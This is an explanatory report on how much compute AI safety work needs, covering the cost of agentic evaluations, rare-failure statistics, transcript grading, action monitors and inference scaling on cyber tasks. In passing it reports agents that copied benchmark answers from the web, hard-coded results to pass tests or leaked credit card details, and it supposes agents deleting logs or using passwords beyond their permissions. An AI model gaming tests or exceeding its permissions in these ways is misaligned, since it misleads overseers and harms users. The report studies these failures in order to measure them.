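# The compute that AI safety work needs: long agentic tests, outside evaluators and large-scale interpretability

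## What compute is and where safety work uses it

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts on aims its developers never intended. Much of the practical work involves running AI models. Researchers set a model long tasks to find out what it can do, record the numbers it computes internally, train it to behave differently, and screen its output once customers have access. All of that takes compute, the computing work that AI chips do. The same chips train new models and serve paying customers, so safety work has to compete for them. Compute is also expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

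### How people count compute

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To process text, a chip converts it into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, billions of times. Graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, can do huge numbers of these multiplications at once, so AI companies rent them by the hundred thousand.

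The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, has an on-paper speed of 1,979 teraFLOP per second with compact 8-bit numbers, or nearly two million billion operations every second. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing only this specification. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP per second, counts as about two thirds of an H100. The conversion leaves out memory and network speed, though both affect how much useful work a chip does.

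A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. At its theoretical top speed, an H100 would do about 7 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. AI companies' customers mostly deal with tokens, which are pieces of text that are often parts of words, and many pay for each token a model reads or writes. All these amounts are eventually converted to dollars. According to Epoch AI's figures, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024.

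A budget can be converted into a number of chips using an hourly price. Epoch AI took Anthropic's estimated spending rate at the end of 2024, about $3.6 billion a year, and divided it by $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year. This gave about 209,000 H100-equivalent chips, with a 90% interval from 145,000 to 298,000. The choice of unit can matter even more than this uncertainty. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity, measured in electrical power, at about three quarters of OpenAI's at the end of that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including growth late in the year, cheaper chips and differences in accounting, but does not settle on one.

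Token prices are also an imperfect measure of compute because they include the seller's margin. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. On average, customers paid almost seven dollars for each dollar of serving cost. This ratio covers all products, and resellers take a cut of the revenue, so it doesn't show the margin on any one model. Still, a safety test can cost far more at list price than when the company runs it internally, even though the chips do the same work.

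### Two approximations

Two rules of thumb connect tokens to FLOP. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training data:

- inference (running a trained model) takes about 2 × N FLOP per token;
- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP in total.

The 2 arises because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. During training, the chip does this forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute because the chip must compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per weight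 per token, bringing the total to about six. Researchers still use this factor of six. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models scale, uses it to estimate training compute for language models.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the H100's full on-paper speed, that is about 168,000 chip-hours, or about $340,000 at $2 an hour. The actual cost would be higher because no real run reaches that speed, and the estimate leaves out the experiments that come before the run. Running the finished model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a million tokens would take one H100 a little under two minutes at full speed. The model would have to process 6 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training.

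Many current models send each token through only some of their weights, and for those models N should count only the weights in use. The approximations leave out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, and that work grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts were 1,024 tokens long. Their fuller formula for the forward pass is 2N + 2 × layers × text length × width, where width is how many numbers the model carries along for each token. Suppose the invented model has 80 layers and a width of 10,000, which gives roughly 100 billion parameters in a standard design. The attention term then equals the 2N term at a text length of 120,000 tokens, so the simple rule gives only half the compute needed. Some designs reduce the compute that attention uses, but a test in which a model works for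 hours can easily build up a text of that length.

### The uses that compete for the chips

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. Their categories are an adequate list of the competing uses.

AI companies use compute to serve customers, running inference for people who use a chat application, a coding tool or a programming interface. They also run safeguard classifiers, which are models that check this traffic for misuse. Capability research covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of training data, and the training of more capable models. Safety research with little or no benefit to capability is classed separately, as non-capabilities R&D. Companies also run their own models internally for coding agents, for evaluations and for the practice attempts from which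 a model learns in reinforcement learning. Total internal use is not a measure of safety compute, because it includes both dangerous-capability tests and agents writing code for the next model. Finally, some chips are idle because they are spares for failures, in machines that are down, or in new racks that are not yet in use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites the organisation's earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs that produce models for release. It says the pattern appears at other companies too. A safety project's compute use will therefore look larger against one final training run than against the whole research compute budget.

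Companies divide their compute between research and customers differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was roughly half R&D and half inference. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. It also estimated that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion bill went to training, research and internal use.

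In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but does not disclose how it divides it. It also says that customer demand has consistently exceeded the available compute. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its supply of chips is more or less fixed over a few months. Safety research therefore takes compute time from other work unless it can use idle machines. Spare chips are of limited use for long experiments because they have to be free as soon as another chip fails.

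### What safety work runs on the chips

Agentic evaluations are tests in which a model acts over many steps with tools. The chips' work in these tests is inference. The model reads its instructions and writes an action, such as a command to a computer. Ordinary processors carry out the command, the software around the model adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A question with a one-line answer might take a few hundred tokens, whereas a long task can take millions. Evaluators also repeat each task, because one run is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. By the simple rule, a set of tests that used 10 billion tokens on the invented model above would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one six-hundredth of the training run. Attention over long texts would add to that.

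Outside evaluators are organisations that test a company's models without belonging to the company. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) among the evaluators the company has worked with. Like in-house tests, their tests use compute for inference on the company's model, and sometimes for further training to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. A newer arrangement places evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, sets out a plan to give these evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Much of an embedded evaluator's work, such as reading records and interviewing staff, takes hardly any compute, but repeating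 the company's experiments or running new ones takes a lot.

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes on the way to its output. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and save its activations, the numbers that arise inside it. This takes one forward pass per token, plus storage. Often they then train a second network on the activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to represent them using a few features from a large dictionary. Its training compute follows the same factor of six, with the autoencoder's parameters as N. A probe, a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations, needs very little compute by comparison. Methods that trace an output back to its internal causes may also need backward passes, each of which takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

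### Costs that come once and costs that return

Some of this spending happens once. A team that invents an interpretability method or designs a set of test tasks pays for the experiments needed to develop it, and the result stays useful for later models, though test tasks become too easy as models improve.

Other safety work has to be repeated for every new model. A company must rerun its evaluations on each one, and often on intermediate versions. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations of a particular model, so a new model generally needs a new autoencoder. Safety training also starts over. The compute this work needs rises with the size of the model and the number of releases in a year.

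Monitoring and safeguards use compute on every token or every action. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that the company screens every action before the agent carries it out, which came to more than a billion decisions that month. The two approximations show how this compute adds up. If a monitor with 10 billion parameters, a tenth of the invented model's size, reads every token once, it adds only about 10% to the compute used for inference. After 60 trillion tokens, however, the monitor has used as much compute as the model's whole training run. On a heavily used model, a check that takes little compute per token can therefore use more in total than one-time work such as training.

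### Work that serves both safety and capability

The compute used for safety is harder to add up because many jobs are both safety work and capability work. After the main training run, companies refine a model further in post-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that these techniques can improve a model's reasoning or stop it from going along with malicious requests, and one run may well do both. An agentic test of dangerous abilities also shows the capability team where the model still fails, and interpretability research may reveal a fault whose repair improves the product.

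Definitions differ on how to classify such jobs. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even when safety benefits too. Anthropic's rule, as reported by Reuters, counts compute that advances both equally as capability work. A job that advances safety more than capability could therefore count as safety work under Anthropic's rule, but Dean and Larsen would count it as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track what really improves capability. They want a definition that can slow AI progress, so they prefer to err by calling harmless work capability work. That is sensible for their purpose, but a safety share calculated using such a definition will be low.

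The safety share of compute also depends on what the total includes. Anthropic's published figure, about 6% in one week of July 2026, is a share of the compute for AI research and development, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) also reports the company's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A large share of a company's researchers could therefore work on safety while using a small share of its chips, so readers can't tell from the compute figure alone whether a safety team has what it needs.

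## What one long agentic test costs, and how many are needed

A safety team can work out much of its need for compute from the tests it plans to run. For an agentic evaluation, the model's part of the bill is:

cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

Sandboxes, graders and human work add to the cost. A sandbox is a sealed-off computer where the agent's commands run. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether a run succeeded. In the formula, the number of tokens per run and the number of runs are hard to keep low, because tokens grow faster than the number of steps and rarer failures take more runs to find.

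### Why tokens grow faster than steps

At each step, an agent's scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and instructions) sends the model the instructions and every earlier action and result. The customer pays for the old text again each time.

Let c be the number of tokens at the start and d the number that each step adds. The model reads c tokens on the first call, c + d on the second, and c + (T − 1)d on call T. The total over T calls is Tc + dT(T − 1)/2, which for a long run is about Tc + dT²/2. Doubling the number of steps doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

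Suppose an agent makes 500 calls to a model. Its context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call, of which the model writes 400 and the tools return 600. Input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25. Because the model rereads the whole context at each call, it reads about 127 million tokens over the run, although the finished record is only 505,000 tokens long. Reading costs $636 and writing costs $5, so the run costs about $640. In a run of 1,000 calls, the model would read about 505 million tokens, roughly four times as many.

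Sellers lower this cost by caching. The chips keep the numbers that the model computed for the earlier text, so the next call has to process only the new tokens in full. If cached tokens cost $0.50 per million, the run costs about $71: $63 for rereading old text, $2.50 for reading new text the first time and $5 for output. This leaves out the extra fee that some sellers charge for writing to the cache. The discount is lost if the old text changes or the cache expires, which can happen while the model waits for a slow tool. Even with caching, the cost grows quadratically, so 1,000 calls cost about $267, nearly four times as much as 500. Later calls cost more, and the last 250 account for about $51 of the $71.

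With context compaction, the total number of tokens an agent reads grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls. When the record reaches a set length, the model writes a summary and continues from that. If the agent in the example cuts its record from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 each time, it reads a little over 50,000 tokens per call on average, however long it works. Over the 500 calls, it reads about 26 million tokens, at a cost of about $22 with caching. But summaries lose detail, and an agent may fail only because a summary left out an instruction. If an evaluator's compaction method differs from the finished product's, the evaluator is testing a different system from the one customers will use.

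Contexts of this size occur in practice. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, logged 35.8 billion tokens over 671,571 recorded calls, or about 53,000 per call. At list prices with cached input, the logged model use cost $95,600.

### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

A few runs per task give a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. But many safety tests look for rare harmful behavior, such as deleting a user's files to get round an error, and a few runs without it are very weak evidence that the model never does it.

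Suppose the model fails in a fraction p of runs and each run is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, the evaluator finds the value of p that makes this chance 5% and treats any higher failure rate as ruled out with 95% confidence. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three.

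After ten clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, according to the exact formula (ten runs are too few for the approximation). To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean runs, which cost about $213,000 for one scenario at $71 each. They would cost $1.9 million without caching and about $66,000 with the compaction described above. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs about 4,700 runs to reach 1 in 1,000.

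A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not an especially strict standard for a widely used system. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents working on Anthropic's internal platform were on a single run, then at that rate about 30 of the runs under way at any moment would fail.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, and so does the number of runs needed.

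The bound also covers only the conditions tested, so 3,000 runs of one scenario are no evidence about a different one. The evaluator could instead run 300 scenarios ten times each, and the bound would then apply to the average failure rate over scenarios of that kind. But if the model fails 10% of the time in one of those scenarios, there is a 35% chance that its ten runs will include no failures.

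Tasks do differ this much in practice. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site for sharing models and data, cites a result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed on all eight runs of a task. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%. It is much higher because agents pass some tasks almost every time and others rarely, so an average success rate is a poor guide to any one task.

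### What evaluators have paid

Most published costs are for much shorter runs than the 500-call example. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens, or about $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per run.

The cost of a run varied widely. One pass over ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one over Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, cost more than $450. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected to pay about $20,000. On the same benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, with accuracies two percentage points apart. The two combinations used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the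 scaffold can't account for the whole ninefold gap, though Kapoor and colleagues use the pair to show how much scaffolds matter. A higher reasoning setting, which uses more tokens, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. It reports a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, each a pass over a whole benchmark. These totals mostly cover one attempt per task. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts at every task in the original study would have raised the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

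Exgentic, a software framework for testing general-purpose agents, offers a more controlled comparison. It was used to test five agents with three language models on six benchmarks, 90 combinations in all, according to *General Agent Evaluation*. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, according to Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard Data*, and every agent ran under the same resource limits. Hugging Face puts the total cost at $22,000, an average of about $244 per combination, and reports a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. An evaluator who knows only the model and the benchmark could therefore misjudge the cost by more than a factor of ten.

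More recent models show the same unpredictability. The OpenHands Index is a public leaderboard that records what each model costs to run in the OpenHands coding agent. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, took these prices for a single pass from it in June 2026:

| Model | Commit0 (54 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWT-bench (500 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) |
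|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | $297 | $935 | $810 | $641 |
| GPT-5.5 | $300 | $122 | $760 | $460 | $1,453 |
| Claude 5 | $674 | $1,305 | $715 | $735 | $2,270 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and by far the cheapest on Commit0. Each model's price per token is the same across the table, so the reversal must come from how many tokens each model used on each benchmark. A SWE-bench Verified task cost between $1.43 and $1.87, a small fraction of what the 500-call run cost.

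Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is closer to that run in cost. Models have to prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, using Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none. Astra's full run cost roughly $20,000, nearly the maximum of 68 × $300, because almost every attempt used up its budget.

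Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems. Successful attempts at the same problem varied widely in cost. Six at one conjecture cost from $47 to $271, and two at another cost $405 and $1,384. Three of the five problems were solved only in attempts that cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut those attempts off.

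A few failed attempts can't rule out much. For example, Astra made between two and five attempts at most of the problems it didn't solve. After three failures, its success rate on a problem could still be as high as 63%, by the same reasoning as for harmful failures. Epoch AI doesn't count the extra attempts towards the benchmark score.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) confirms that these are list prices, so a developer would probably pay much less to run the same test on its own chips.

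### Sandboxes, graders and people

The sandbox adds little to the cost of many coding tests, because ordinary processors are cheap next to a large model. It becomes a large part of the cost when the task itself needs AI chips. In MLE-Bench, agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions and work on each for 24 hours with a dedicated GPU, which takes 1,800 GPU-hours. At the $1.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes, that comes to $2,700, about half the total cost of roughly $5,500. The robot study used 12,103 logged H100-hours in addition to its $95,600 of model use. At $2 an hour, the chips would add about $24,000, a quarter of the token bill.

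Tests also take engineers' time. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for their leaderboard, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. Running tasks one after another could take weeks. The team cut the running time to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once, but the model seller's rate limits restrict how many tasks can run in parallel.

Grading an agentic test can cost more than running it. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and a second model grades the attempts against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face estimates that running the agent on all 20 papers costs about $8,000 and that grading costs $1,320 with a small model as judge. With the larger model o1 as judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, which is about twice the cost of running the agent.

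A proof in Lean is much cheaper to grade because a program checks it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, contrast their benchmark with First Proof, a project in which 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Referees must repeat this work for every new system. But automatic checking moves work from the referee to the model. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model might find a correct proof and still reach its spending limit before writing the proof in Lean.

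An exact checker like this rarely exists for harmful behaviour, so a person or a language model has to read the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used a tool called Docent, in which language models search transcripts for behaviour that the researchers describe. In eight cases an agent had found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests. Some of the worst behaviour didn't affect the score. On web tasks, an agent that leaks a user's credit card details gets the same zero as one that gives no answer.

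While reviewing transcripts, the team also found that the prompt in one of its own scaffolds, used for the airline-support test, contained examples from the benchmark. The team had already paid for the runs and had to throw out the results. Reviewing a small batch of transcripts before the main run would have cost far less.

Having a model read the transcript of the 500-call run once takes 505,000 input tokens and costs about $2.50, which adds less than 4% to the run's $71 cost. Having it read all 3,000 transcripts would cost about $7,600. Having a person skim each one for even an hour, at $120 an hour, would cost $360,000, more than the runs themselves. In practice, people can read only the transcripts the model flags and a sample of the rest. Kapoor and colleagues checked flagged transcripts by hand to see how often the flags were right. To estimate how many failures the model misses, an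 evaluator also has to check unflagged transcripts, which takes a very large sample when failures are rare.

Measuring human performance is expensive for the same reason. METR's RE-Bench has only seven research-engineering tasks, each with a limit of eight hours on one to six H100s. A single pass through all seven takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, which Hugging Face prices at $140 to $840. For the human comparison, experts made 71 attempts. If each attempt took the full eight hours at $120 an hour, the experts' time would have cost about $68,000, roughly eighty times the highest compute price for one pass.

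Each additional long task therefore needs many hours of expert work before anyone can interpret a model's score on it, and the task may not stay useful for long. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 FrontierMath Erdős problems, all of which had been open in August. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. Future models may learn the published proofs in training, and Epoch AI plans to exclude the solved problems when it compares those models.

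### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

As models take on longer tasks, testing them at the limit of their ability could cost more, both because the tasks are longer and because each hour's worth of work may cost more. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) argues that the hourly cost is probably rising too.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Ord calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at that horizon by the horizon's length. He used METR's chart of how each model's horizon grows as it spends more on a task. On each curve, he found the point where the hourly cost is lowest and the point where the curve flattens, with 10% more spending extending the horizon by only 1%. The lowest costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet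 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, against about $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called the evidence for this moderate, and warned that the chart covered few models and that METR appeared to have estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1, an older and expensive model.

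A reply published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion using METR's data on individual runs. For successful runs on tasks close to each model's horizon, it divided the cost of the run by what a person would have cost. The median ratio was about 3% for current frontier models and had not risen across model generations. When the analysis counted only successes that cost at most 1/32 as much as a person, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

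The two results differ largely because of how they handle the budget. A model's overall horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks well beyond that horizon, so the budget needed to reach the horizon must cover those longer, more expensive tasks. Ord divided that budget by the shorter horizon. For GPT-5, the reply found a median cost of $1.29 for successful runs on tasks of one to two hours, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10. The reply has the better evidence on the cost of AI labour, but METR's data gave only total token counts, so it had to assume an even split between input and output. Successful runs may also be cheaper than failed ones, although adding the failed runs changed the medians little for most models.

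An evaluator pays for failed runs too, and its bill depends on the mean cost per run, which a few very long runs can pull far above the median. METR also keeps running a model until more spending no longer helps, to be sure it has found the model's best performance. For such tests, Ord's larger budgets are a better guide to how much money to set aside.

Even at a constant 3%, testing gets more expensive as tasks get longer. At $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 for each hour the task would take a person. A 20-hour task would cost about $72 per run, close to the 500-call example, and a 40-hour task would cost twice that. The total cost of 3,000 runs at the limit of a model's ability therefore doubles each time the horizon does.

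### Ways to spend less, and what they miss

Shi and colleagues try to save money by stopping runs early. In one example from their paper, an agent fixed a bug at step 23, then spent another 22 steps on tests without changing the source code again. Their method, EarlyEval, trains two small classifiers on records of other agents' runs. One predicts success and the other predicts failure, using signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. If either classifier's confidence is high enough after a step, the run stops and the prediction becomes the score. The classifiers take well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so checking every step adds almost no computation.

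The researchers trained the method on more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks and tested it on agents that were not in the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early, and 95% of the predictions that led to those stops were right. This saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens, and it changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. The token saving is larger because an agent rereads the most text in the last steps of a run. The success classifier was much weaker on an unfamiliar scaffold. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, only 69% of its predictions of success were right at the chosen setting.

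Early stopping has three problems when the failures being measured are rare. First, an error in 5% of the stopped runs means that about 1.7% of all runs get the wrong result, which is seventeen times the 1-in-1,000 rate that evaluators might want to measure in a safety test. Second, the classifiers need examples of failures to learn from, and at that rate 21,000 runs would contain only about 21. Third, an agent can do harm after the task looks finished. It might fix the bug and then delete a log or change a setting that it had no permission to touch, and early stopping removes those steps. Early stopping is safer for tests of ordinary ability, where evaluators compare average scores. If the ability is dangerous, stopping the runs that look hopeless may hide the occasional one that recovers.

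Using fewer tasks also saves money. Hugging Face reports that benchmarks of short questions can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 with nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the largest reduction it reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5, from keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents passed. Tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails do little to separate models, so they can be dropped from a ranking, but a safety evaluator may need them. The first sign of a new dangerous ability is success on a task that no earlier model could do, and a rare harmful action may occur on a task that every agent appears to complete safely.

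The opposite approach, adding more tasks, has limits as well. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to find out where differences in agents' scores come from. They treat the reliability of a ranking as the share of variation that reflects lasting differences between models. For one benchmark:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(ts))

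Here M is the variation between models, MT is the extra variation because some models suit some tasks, MS is the extra variation because some models suit some scaffolds, and E is the remaining variation. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the second and last terms of the denominator but doesn't change MS/s. If M and MS are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't rise above two thirds, however many tasks the evaluator adds. In the actual data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. According to the statistical model's projections, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, and careful allocation could cut costs by up to 83%.

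Hardy and colleagues studied rankings, so these savings don't carry over directly to the search for rare failures. Their finding about scaffolds still matters for that search, because if a change of scaffold can alter which tasks a model solves, it may also alter when the model misbehaves. In that case, 3,000 clean runs in one scaffold would not show that the model is safe in another.

Forecasting offers larger savings for rare failures, because the evaluator can study the steps that lead to a failure without waiting for them all to occur by chance. Suppose that in 1 run out of 50 an agent finds a password it should not use, and then uses it 1 time in 20, so the failure happens in 1 run out of 1,000. The evaluator could make 500 full runs, in about ten of which the agent would find the password. She could save the agent's state at that point in each of the ten and restart from it 40 times,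 which should produce about 20 failures. If the agent finds the password halfway through, each restart costs about $52, and the total is about $56,000. Three thousand full runs would cost $213,000 and produce only about three failures.

The ten saved states may not be typical, though, and 40 restarts from one state are much less informative than 40 independent runs. The estimate also covers only failures that begin with the password, so it leaves out any in which the agent gets into the system another way. Restarting suits failures that come late in a run, because the evaluator runs the early steps only once. But she has to know what leads up to the failure before she can choose where to restart.

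Evaluators can also forecast failures by scoring each run on how close it came to failing, then extrapolating from the highest scores to a much larger number of runs. This method needs no saved states, but the score must rise steadily as a run approaches failure. If the agent behaves normally until a single unexpected step, the forecast will be too low. An evaluator can't tell from clean runs alone whether failures would develop gradually or suddenly. To check the forecast, she has to count failures in a much larger set of runs, at least for a few scenarios where the expense is acceptable.

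## How the inference budget changes what a test finds

In every agentic test, the evaluator sets an inference budget, which is the most tokens, money or time a model may use on one attempt, often with cost in mind. If the model reaches the limit before it finishes, the attempt counts as a failure, so the score doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks an ability and one that needed a larger budget. The $300 limit on the Erdős problems would have hidden three of GPT-6 Astra's solutions. A similar limit on a test of breaking into a computer network can make a dangerous ability look absent.

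*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) writes what a test measures as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), the expected success rate of model M under protocol π, the rules for how it may use its attempts. D is the set of tasks, I the information the model can see, E the environment, H the scaffold and B the budget. Changing any of these can change the result, so a success rate describes the model under those test conditions.

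An evaluator can measure how the token budget affects the score without repeating the test at every budget. She runs each attempt with a high limit and records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The share of attempts that had succeeded by t tokens is the score that a limit of t would have produced. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, because an agent that knew it had 2 million tokens might plan differently from one that knew it had 50 million.

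### Ways to spend a larger budget

The evaluator can let one attempt run longer, usually with context compaction so that the record still fits in the context window. The agent then has time to explore, notice mistakes and recover from them. The evaluator can also let the agent submit several answers within the attempt and tell it after each one whether the answer was right. In ordinary use, an agent can get this kind of feedback by running code or checking a proof, but not by giving a medical opinion.

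Another option is to start several independent attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But if the total budget is fixed, each of the ten attempts gets a tenth of the tokens, and its chance of success falls if that is too few to finish the task. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy for a hacker because a break-in either gives access to the machine or fails.

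### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, an AI security company, published a test of how much a larger inference budget improves AI models' hacking. Each ran part of its private set of cyber tasks on frontier models released by the end of November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and that both used compaction or something similar. The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field, while older models gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

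These runs were fairly cheap. An AISI run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At AISI's average, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. To show how this could affect a risk assessment, it gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model's success rate would be about zero at 1 million tokens, so an evaluator with that limit would probably report that the model couldn't do these tasks.

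AISI warns that the results cover only cyber tasks, that it can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the scaffold, and that it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely. It also mentions METR results suggesting that some software tasks may not benefit in the same way.

### Seven benchmarks with the same method

In June, AISI researchers tested six models on five benchmarks outside security (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). They used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all with the same scaffold and budgets. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on its submissions and five without. An attempt could include up to 999 submissions, but it ended early if a second model judged three in a row to be equivalent.

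The study also reused AISI's earlier results from two cyber benchmarks, collected under a similar protocol with feedback. One is a set of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The newest model in these data was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

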